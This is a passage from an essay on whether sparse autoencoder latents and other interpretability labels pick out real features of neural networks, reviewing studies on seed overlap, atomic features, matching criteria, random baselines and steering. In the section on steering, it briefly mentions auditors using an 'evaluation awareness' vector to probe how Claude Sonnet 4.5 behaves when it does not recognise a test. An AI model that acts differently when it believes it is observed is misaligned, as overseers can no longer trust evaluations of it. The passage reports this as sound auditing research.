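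Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Many of the unshared latents were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to predict where the latent would be active, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE might have missed the country-name feature.

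A realist could reply that each SAE finds part of a longer list of true features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each were unique to it. In the simplest version of the realist's reply, every feature on the list is equally likely to be found. Only about 1% of the latents in each SAE would then be unique, because each latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from each of the other eight SAEs, and 0.58⁸ is about 0.013.

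So this version is wrong, but a realist can still say that some features are much easier to find than others. The latents that were active most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one, but quite a few unshared latents were active more often than shared ones. The number of unique latents also fell so slowly with each new seed that some might remain no matter how many SAEs were trained.

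The 30% overlap also depended on how the researchers trained the SAEs. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. It was higher in SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of their latents than in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs with such a penalty and found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

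Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between seeds by the fact that training can end in many different solutions, none of which a small adjustment would improve. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses. This is a fair conclusion about SAEs, but an unreliable search can return several answers even when only one is correct, so we can't tell from the differences between seeds alone whether the network has a correct set of features.

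### What an SAE's design can and cannot find

Even a perfectly reliable search would find only what the SAE's design allows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point, citing work by Hindupur and colleagues on the assumptions built into different designs. For example, someone who picks a TopK SAE, which discards the weakest latents, assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important.

An SAE's design can also determine whether a single latent can capture a given feature. Suppose a model represents size along a line, with small things at 1, medium things at 2 and large things at 3. In a common design, the SAE computes a latent's strength from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then replaces any negative result with zero. Because medium is halfway between small and large, the result for medium things before this last step is halfway between the results for small and large things.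 If it is positive, at least one of those results must be positive too, so no amount of training can make a latent of this design respond only to medium things.

A TopK SAE that keeps one latent per input can do this. Suppose the results for three latents are 5 − 2x, 2 and 2x − 3, where x is the size.

| Size | First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Latent that stays active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
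| Small (x = 1) | 3 | 2 | −1 | First |
| Medium (x = 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Second |
| Large (x = 3) | −1 | 2 | 3 | Third |

One design would therefore find a latent for *medium* and the other would not, although the model is the same. As a conventionalist can point out, researchers only see features through a design that people chose, but they can also work out what a design is unable to detect and try another. Astronomers do the same when they build a telescope without ordinary glass because they know it blocks much ultraviolet light.

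### The atomic theory

The evidence so far mostly counts against the idea that a network has a single correct set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the observed variations are compatible with this idea, and that it also makes predictions.

Like Elhage and colleagues, they assume that each representation is a weighted sum of feature directions. They also assume that at most K features are present at a time, and that the directions differ enough for someone to work out the weights from the sum. They call these features atomic. They define a dictionary as a set of directions together with a rule that sets the weight of each direction for any input. Its description length is the largest number of directions it uses for any one input.

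They prove that, under certain conditions, no dictionary that reproduces the representations exactly can have a shorter description length than the atomic dictionary, however many directions it contains. A different dictionary of the same size must have a longer description length, and a smaller dictionary must have one at least twice as long. If a model had a million atomic features and used at most 50 at once, a dictionary with even one direction fewer would need at least 100 directions for some inputs.

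The main condition is that every combination of K features occurs in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes do not meet this condition, because nothing is both red and blue, and each colour and shape is either fully present or absent. That is why the dictionary of nine combinations could do better than the dictionary of six. If blue and square came in degrees, a latent that always adds them equally could not reproduce an input with 0.3 of blue and 0.9 of square. The closest it could get is 0.6 of each.

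Real texts probably don't meet this condition either, since no collection of texts covers every combination of dozens of topics. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which a network would have one best dictionary, but it does not show that any network has one. Peng and colleagues admit that someone could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from her window every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, she would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to use both. With "tree" and "sidewalk", she would still have two words, but would need only one to describe a lone tree. Peng and colleagues think this creates pressure to use the ordinary words.

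The strength of the pressure depends on what she sees and whether she counts the average description or the longest. With the invented words, a tree by a sidewalk takes one word and a lone tree takes two, while the ordinary words reverse these counts. If more than half the trees she describes are by sidewalks, the invented words give shorter descriptions on average. This saving doesn't matter in the theorem, which is only about the longest description. But averages do affect an SAE with a penalty on total strength, which may be one reason such SAEs learn combinations.

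A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold every atomic feature. They should still find the most common features, and find more as they grow, provided that researchers choose roughly the right number of active latents and no two features always occur together. The theorem guarantees little. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an SAE has to be 100 times larger to guarantee ten times as many features. In simulations, SAEs found many more features than the theorem guarantees.

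### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that software can search or compare texts. The main SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

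The second was that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both collections. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. In one pair, one SAE learned from datasets built with Wikipedia and the other from datasets built without it. Peng and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Pairs of PCA results shared at most 15% of their directions, with a median of 1%. This suggests that similarity between the texts is not enough to explain why the SAEs agreed.

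The third prediction, about splitting, was that a general feature should disappear as the SAE grows and then come back. Suppose a model has features for *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. An SAE with room for only one latent will learn one that is active for all pets. With room for two, it will do best with one for *pet and dog* and one for *pet and cat*, so no latent will be active for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn all three features.

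Peng and colleagues found that in an SAE with 512 latents, the latent for things that begin with "a" was active for 96% of those that begin with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the share fell to 24%, because another latent was active for "ab" instead. With 131,072 latents, it rose back to 95%. This is good evidence against the common belief that larger SAEs only divide features more finely.

However, the larger SAEs could also use more latents at once, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many as the larger ones, the general feature no longer disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly. If so, part of the earlier evidence against a single correct set of features came from a badly chosen limit.

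| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Number of latents | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random seed | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random seed | About 131,000 | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | Size | 4,096, compared with five larger SAEs | 72.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, Nemotron | Size | 4,096, compared with five larger SAEs | 69.4% |
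| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Training texts | 16,384 | 26–59% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose studied layers inside language models, while Peng and colleagues studied the final output of embedding models. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test that both of a latent's directions had to pass. The share of matching latents can also fall while their number rises. In the table, 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000 latents, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000. These figures come from different models, so they don't prove anything about the effect of size, but they fit the idea that larger SAEs find more of the common features along with many rare ones.

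Still, about three in ten latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had no match in at least one larger SAE, and in some pairs of SAEs trained on different texts, nearly three quarters had no match. Peng and colleagues suggest that many unmatched latents are "molecules", mixtures of atomic features that tend to occur together. In one SAE for Gemini, a single latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

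This explanation could make the theory too easy to defend, since its supporters could count every latent that matches as an atom and every one that doesn't as a molecule. But the explanation also predicts that molecules sharing an atom will point in similar directions, and that this similarity will disappear once a larger SAE separates the atoms. As predicted, for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median similarity between directions fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072.

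Nobody knows whether the latents in the largest SAE are atoms. Peng and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for atoms, and a larger SAE might divide them again. The results also may not hold for the layers inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test. Their evidence supports a stable core of common features, but it is much weaker support for the idea that each network has one complete set, or that different networks have the same one. Only about 11,000 latents in the largest SAE for Gemini matched latents in the largest SAE for Nemotron.

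### When are two latents the same feature?

All these percentages depend on what counts as a match, and even the atomic theory does not fully settle that. Suppose *pet* and *dog* have perpendicular directions p and d of length 1, and both features have strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. Their sum is p + d, which equals 3p + (d − 2p). One SAE might use d for dogs, while another uses d − 2p and triples the strength of *pet* whenever there is a dog. Both would reconstruct the activations exactly, and their latents would be active for the same texts. But the similarity between d and d − 2p is only 0.45, so a test that compares directions with a threshold of 0.7 would count the two dog latents as different. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that directions are not strictly unique in such cases, and they treat the SAEs as equivalent because the same latents are active.

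In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) study this problem more generally. They compare latents by direction, by when and how strongly they are active, and by effect, meaning how the model's output changes when researchers remove a latent's contribution. They prove that comparisons by direction and by activation can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct every input exactly.

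For example, two SAEs might both divide *pet* into a latent for dogs and a latent for cats, with all four latents pointing in the same direction. If no text mentions both animals, the dog latent in one SAE and the cat latent in the other have a similarity of 1 in direction and 0 in activation. Conversely, suppose thunder and lightning always occur together with equal strength, and a model represents them with perpendicular directions. If two SAEs each have one latent for thunder and another for lightning, the thunder latent in one SAE and the lightning latent in the other have a similarity of 0 in direction and 1 in activation.

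Comparing latents by their effects on the output can give yet another answer. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two latents' effects is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of the output changes their directions cause. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the similarity of the effects is 0.4. Even two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the rest of the model maps them to the same change in the output.

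The threshold matters as well as the criterion. Suppose one SAE divides another's latent into n latents that share its direction and account for equal parts of its activity. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity in activation between the original and each part is then 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7, the original and each part would therefore count as the same feature if there are two parts, but not if there are three.

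Suvorikova and colleagues measure how each latent's activity is distributed among its counterparts in the other SAE, which avoids this all-or-nothing choice. In their simplified model of absorption, if the latent for "lion" absorbs 30% of the activity of the latent for words that begin with L, the measure assigns 30% to the "lion" latent and 70% to the L latent. Researchers still have to decide whether to compare directions, activations or effects.

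The conventionalist is right that we can't say how many features two SAEs share until someone has chosen a criterion and a threshold, and the same is probably true of how many features a network has. Gold has less of this problem, because its density, melting point and atomic number all pick out the same metal. Tests on latents can give different results even when we might expect them to agree.

But as with the weeding robot, people choose the test and not its result. They also have reasons for their choice. Someone who wants to detect a topic needs a latent that is active for the right texts, while someone who wants to steer a model needs one with the right effect. Some divisions do poorly on any of these tests, such as the latent for words that begin with L except for "lion".

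A realist's best candidates for real features are latents that keep the same direction, activation and effect when researchers change the size, the seed and the training texts. If most of what a network does depended on such latents, the choice of criterion would matter little in practice. If only a small part did, the network would have a few features that everyone has to recognise and many others that depend on which criterion we choose.

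## When an understandable feature is wrong about the model

Suppose a network of sixty layers draws whatever animal a user asks for. The first thirty layers compute fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its size, furriness and tail length. The last thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture, using the same geometric steps for a giraffe as for an elephant but with different numbers.

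Researchers then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the later layers while people ask for many different animals. It will probably learn one latent for *giraffe* and another for *elephant*, and a larger SAE might learn one for *fat giraffe*, because these latents reduce the sparsity penalty. If the fifty attributes have perpendicular directions and a giraffe has strength 1 on each, a separate latent for each attribute would give a penalty of 50. A single giraffe latent could rebuild the same activations with a penalty of √50, or about 7.1.

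The label *giraffe* correctly describes when the latent is active, but no step in the later layers is specific to giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn. It could do this even if its training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could not produce those numbers. Someone who thought the network looked up a stored animal would not expect this.

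A defender of SAEs can reply that drawing animals would be only one of a language model's thousands of tasks. An SAE that had to cover all of them might not have enough latents to give each of 1,000 animals its own, and might do better with fifty latents for the attributes. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often SAEs mislead people in this way.

### Labels that fit only some of the texts

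To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often read the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another collection seemed to have a different one. They called this an interpretability illusion and also found it for other directions in activation space. They attributed it partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of English.

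Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for song titles, 4 for dates and 1 for everything else. In a collection of sentences with many dates but no song titles, the sentences that activate the neuron most will all contain dates, so *date* will look like a perfect label.

A label can also be too broad, and automated tests can miss this mistake. In a common test, a language model reads a latent's label and uses it to distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that do not. Suppose a latent labelled *harmful request* is active for only half of all harmful requests. The label will still score almost perfectly, because few random texts contain a harmful request.

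Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for cases where a latent fails to activate on texts similar to those that activate it. They collected 15 texts that activated a latent, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and measured the fraction of new texts that activated it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. The language model saw the texts but no label for the latent, so a badly worded label could not lower the result.

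They tried this on an SAE with about a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts resembled the originals, people rated them without knowing which ones had activated the latent. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had not activated it indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had.

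About 6% of these very readable latents therefore missed at least half of the texts that fitted them. Most readable latents did well, but Tian and colleagues excluded nearly four fifths of their original sample because those latents were active too rarely or did not respond to short excerpts. The excluded latents may be less sensitive. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from at least 0.92 with about 65,000 latents to at most 0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which can leave a latent for words that begin with L inactive for "lion".

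### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, provide a way to classify these mistakes. They treat a concept as the set of examples that fall under it, and compare this set with the examples that activate a latent. They also allow a group of latents to represent a concept together, in which case an example has to activate all of them. They distinguish three standards, each stricter than the last:

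- *Detection*: the latent is active for every observed example of the concept, though it may be active for other things too.
- *Separation*: the latent is also inactive for everything else in the observed data.
- *Approximation*: the latent also follows the boundary of the concept outside the observed data.

Let C be the concept, θ the set of examples that activate the latent, and μ a measure of how much of the data a set contains. Detection requires μ(C ∖ θ) = 0, meaning none of the data fall inside C but outside θ. This is a weak standard, since a latent that is always active detects every concept.

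The weeding robot's direction for broad leaves detected the weeds in the lawn and separated them from the grass, but it did not approximate *weed*, because it also responded to lettuce. The neuron for song titles and dates could separate dates from everything else only in a collection without song titles. A *harmful request* latent that misses half of all harmful requests does not even detect its concept.

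Anyone who wants to rely on a label in new situations needs approximation, but this standard is hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues define it over the whole activation space, but people classify texts and pictures, so if no text could produce a certain list of activations, nobody can say whether it belongs to *weed*. Researchers can only test more texts or pictures, and must decide how many errors to tolerate.

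All three standards depend only on when a latent is active, so even perfect approximation would not show that the network computes with the concept. The giraffe latent could meet all three.

### Correcting for coincidences

When there are many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment and accepts any result with a 5% probability of occurring by chance. She should expect about 1,600 false discoveries even if no latent is related to sentiment.

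In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) limits such errors with a statistical method that creates a copy, or knockoff, of each latent. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents but add no information about sentiment. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the latents and knockoffs together. If a latent is informative, the classifier should give it more weight than its knockoff. If it is not, either could get more weight by luck. The number of knockoffs that get much more weight than their latents therefore estimates how many latents get much more weight than their knockoffs by luck.

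Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 latents passed. The method estimates the false discovery rate by adding one to the number of knockoffs that won by the same margin, then dividing by the number of latents that passed. At most 11 knockoffs could therefore have won by that margin, since 12/129 is just under 0.1.

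Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because even a real latent for dates shouldn't be expected to pass a test for sentiment. Passing is also limited evidence, because it links a latent to people's judgements of the sentences, not to anything the model does. The 10% limit assumes that the latents' activity roughly follows a bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly if a latent is usually at zero.

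### Readable latents from networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test their whole procedure by applying it to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, and in another they kept the word embeddings and randomised the rest. They trained SAEs on the random and the original models. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which words activated the latents.

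In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The descriptions worked only about as well as chance in a control that used a trained model but gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

The control suggests that the readable latents come from patterns already in the text, which the random network passes on. If the network receives the same embedding for "Tuesday" each time, it can still produce similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word. Random weights also preserve sums of directions. If an input is 2a + 3b, where a and b are directions, multiplying it by a random matrix M gives 2Ma + 3Mb, which changes the directions but keeps their coefficients.

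The label *Tuesday* is therefore correct about when the latent is active, but its high score doesn't show that the network learned anything about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In later layers of trained models, latents tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they responded to only one or a few words at every depth. They claim only that the usual average scores are not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained networks.

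### Editing facts with random latents

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. The first kept the directions used to rebuild activations at their random starting values. The second let these directions change during training, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third fixed the random weights that determine which texts can activate each latent.

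One of their tests was editing facts. For example, they took the activations for "Paris" and replaced the strengths of some latents with their strengths for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Another test measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE could reconstruct. The table shows results for two SAE designs, one for each test.

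| Restriction on the SAE | Reconstruction | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random ones | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAE whose directions stayed near random ones also had readable latents, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success on these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

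Their conclusion is too strong if it means that the editing test can't distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. The two versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at editing, and the version that matched the ordinary SAE could learn a great deal. A latent that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its own starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

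Still, a score of about 0.6 is surprisingly high for random directions. They probably score this high because the test includes a training step that chooses which of 73,728 latents to copy from "Tokyo". With so many available, some combination will probably produce roughly the right change, even if no latent in it represents a country. A high score is then evidence that the combination is useful for editing, but not that any latent in it is labeled correctly.

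Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. But the best design recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

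### Removing the part that carries the concept

Freiesleben proposes a two-part test that covers both when a part of a model is active and what it does. The part must respond to the concept, and removing it must affect the predictions that depend on the concept.

He uses this test to criticise network dissection, a method for finding concepts in image classifiers. People outline the airplanes in a set of pictures, and researchers compare the outlines with the regions where a unit is most active. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. A score above 0.04 was enough to link a unit to a concept. If each region covers 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 pixels to pass. Even the best published examples scored no more than 0.3, which would require about 46 shared pixels. In one classifier, the method linked up to 37 units to *airplane*.

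The units also did poorly on the second condition. A follow-up study found that removing them reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. Freiesleben concludes that single units probably do not represent these concepts.

However, testing a part by removing it can give the wrong answer. If 37 units carry the same information about airplanes, removing one may change very little because the other 36 are enough. A part can also pass the test without being a unit of the computation. The giraffe latent meets both conditions, since it is active when the network draws a giraffe, and removing its direction sets all fifty attributes to zero, so the giraffe disappears. To find the problem, researchers would have to change one attribute at a time. If they changed only the length of the tail, the network would draw a giraffe with an unusual tail, which they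 could predict from the description in terms of attributes but not from the label *giraffe*.

A label that describes when a latent is active can also be misleading about what the latent does. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active for "the" and the other for possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the latents were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, so anyone who read the texts would label them differently. But when Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to the activations, the model usually became more likely to continue with the word "aim". The two latents' effects were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.943.

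Zhang and Wang also examined more than 600 SAEs. They gave a language model descriptions of latents and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly each text activated a given latent. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the SAE's total activity and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The descriptions were therefore slightly worse for the latents that most affect how people interpret the model.

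### Does steering show that a feature is real?

Ian Hacking proposed a test for whether unobservable things in physics are real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He argued that if people can spray electrons, electrons are real. By analogy, if researchers can steer a model with a feature, perhaps the feature is real.

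But Hacking required more than an intervention that has an effect. The physicists used what they knew about electrons to look for a charge smaller than an electron's, which would have been a sign of a free quark. They were not testing whether electrons exist, and they could rely on electrons as tools because many other experiments had shown what electrons do.

Some uses of steering come close to this. Auditors used the vector for *evaluation awareness* to find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise a test. But they had far less independent evidence about what their vector did than physicists had about electrons. The comparison also fails because nobody doubts that a steering vector exists, since researchers make it themselves. Adding almost any large enough vector to a model's activations will change the output, so researchers still need to find out whether the model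 uses the vector's direction when nobody intervenes, and whether the label describes its content.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that interventions can be misleading about this. They studied subspace patching, an interchange intervention that replaces the activations along chosen directions with those from another input. The problem appears even in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have activations x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so the first neuron has no effect. The second activation is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third neuron.

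The reading along the direction halfway between the first two neurons is proportional to x, so a researcher might label that direction *x*. To test the label, she runs the network with x = 1, which gives activations of 1, 0 and 1. She then replaces the reading along this direction with the reading from a run with x = 3. The activations become 2, 1 and 1, and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as expected if the label is right. If she removes the direction, the activations become 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls to 0.

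The direction passes both Freiesleben's test and the interchange test, yet in normal operation the output comes entirely from the third neuron. The intervention took information from the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, and put it into the second, which normally carries no information. The researcher could discover this by deleting neurons, because deleting the first or the second changes no output, while deleting the third reduces every output to 0. She might also notice that her intervention gave the second neuron an activation of 1, which it never has otherwise.

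Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov and colleagues defined an illusion so broadly that the term can cover explanations researchers would want to accept. Even if Wu and colleagues are right, the three-neuron network shows that a successful intervention is not enough evidence on its own. Steering is better evidence when it keeps activations within their normal range and when other methods have already linked the direction to the same content.

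### Are these only failures of prediction?

The conventionalist can again reply that these labels are wrong only in that they are not useful. The label *date* fails on a collection that includes song titles, *harmful request* fails on half of the relevant texts, and anyone who thinks the network stores whole animals will be wrong about the unicorn.

This reply covers even the three-neuron network. The label *x* seemed useful because the intervention worked perfectly. But suppose an engineer deletes the second neuron to save memory, since its activation is always 0. The network's ordinary outputs stay the same, but the intervention stops working. Someone relying on the label would have expected it to keep working, so the label did lead to a false prediction about a change nobody had tried.

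Networks with random weights are a harder case for the conventionalist. The label *Tuesday* can predict when the latent is active on new text, so it passes an ordinary predictive test. It misleads only someone who takes the latent as a sign of what the network learned. The conventionalist can call this mistake a false prediction too, because that person would expect the latent to disappear when researchers randomise the weights. But hardly anyone would need that prediction for a practical purpose. People care about it because they want to know how training changed the network, which is the kind of question realists wanted interpretation to answer.

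Every label here was easy to understand, and most had passed a test that researchers commonly use. A conventionalist therefore needs the same random baselines and tests of individual neurons as a realist to catch all these failures.

The realist and the conventionalist can still disagree about the giraffe. The realist will say that the description in terms of attributes is correct, because the later layers compute with those variables. The conventionalist will say that it is merely more useful, since someone who knows the fifty numbers can work out that the picture will show a giraffe, but knowing only *giraffe* isn't enough to work out how to get a unicorn. The realist need not object, though, if a user who only wants to know which animal will appear prefers one word to fifty numbers, provided she doesn't mistake the word for an account of how the network draws.

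## Features for which people have no concept

The network that drew giraffes used fifty attributes that people can name, such as size and tail length. Other networks may rely on properties that nobody has a word for. An interpreter who looks only for familiar concepts will either miss these properties or label them with the nearest familiar concept.

Image classifiers provided an early sign of such properties. Researchers can take a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "panda" and change its pixels by amounts too small for people to see, so that the classifier labels it "gibbon". They call the altered picture an adversarial example. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and a classifier calculates its score for *gibbon* by adding the brightness of some pixels and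 subtracting that of the others. Raising each added pixel by 0.01 and lowering each subtracted pixel by 0.01 increases the score by 1,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 3.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued, in work that Freiesleben summarises, that such mistakes occur because networks learn some patterns that people do not use but that reliably go with the right answer, even in new pictures. For example, the typical texture of sweaters is a good clue, but people probably rely on other features that are easier to recognise from a distance. Researchers call such patterns *non-robust features*, because a tiny change to the picture can remove or reverse them. On this view, the noise adds a pattern to the panda picture that usually occurs in pictures of gibbons.

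Freiesleben thinks networks combine such patterns with familiar cues, like shoelaces, and with accidents of the data, like the snow behind the wolves in one set of photographs. Engineers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get excellent results with little new data, so not everything networks learn can be accidental. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. But the success of reused networks doesn't show this, since the features that carry over might mostly be familiar ones.

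### Real properties or artefacts?

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these unfamiliar features are real properties of sweaters and gibbons that people have overlooked, or artefacts of the way people and machines record and process pictures.

Accurate predictions about new pictures do not settle this. Suppose everyone who photographs gibbons uses the same long lens, which leaves a faint pattern on the picture. The pattern will predict *gibbon* in every new photograph these people take, but it comes from the lens. Researchers could test for this by photographing gibbons and pandas with several lenses and checking whether the pattern follows the animal or the lens. The texture of a sweater would pass this test, because it comes from how the wool is knitted, which also helps explain why the sweater stretches. By Khalidi's standard, the texture belongs to a causal network that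 people can study.

Even the lens pattern is real, and someone who repairs cameras might want a concept for it. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of gibbons. A network can also give a real property too much weight. As Freiesleben points out, a panda's shape should outweigh any resemblance between its texture and a gibbon's.

Concept-activation vectors cannot find unfamiliar features, because the user must start from a concept she already has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn a latent for an unfamiliar property, but the latent's automatic label would still consist of existing words.

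### The Actually Smart Hans problem

In Germany in the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out correct answers to arithmetic questions by responding to unconscious movements of the people who asked them. Researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network relies on a cue that won't work elsewhere, such as snow, which won't identify wolves in summer. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite case, in which a network learns from a vast and poorly understood set of data and succeeds by tracking a feature that also holds in new cases. People can't easily recognise this feature, if they can at all, and nobody has a concept for it. Scientists can then make good predictions without understanding why the predictions are good.

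Boge's first example is AlphaFold2, which did far better than 100 rival methods in an international test of protein-structure prediction in 2020. In two thirds of the cases, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that an earlier version of AlphaFold had improved prediction but had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

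However, success like this doesn't prove that a network has found a feature people lack a concept for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible sources of superhuman ability: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. The designers of AlphaFold2 gave it information about the evolution of proteins, the forces between molecules and the geometry of possible structures. AlphaFold2 may succeed by combining more of this known information than anyone can follow. To show that a network is an Actually Smart Hans, researchers would have to find a feature, show that the network uses it and show that people lack a concept for it.

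Boge prefers to say networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. Someone with the concept *red* can combine it freely with others, as the parrot Alex seemed to do when he answered questions about the colour and shape of objects he had never seen. A proxy functions like a concept in many situations but fails in others, in ways that show it is only a proxy. If Boge is right, a network probably can't explain its discovery to us, so people have to extract it.

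### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test case because people have recorded centuries of chess knowledge and programs now play far better than any human. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

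In another chess network, such correspondences may weaken in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. But the deeper layers may discard information that the network no longer uses, or store it in a form that is harder to read, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that alien concepts have replaced human ones.

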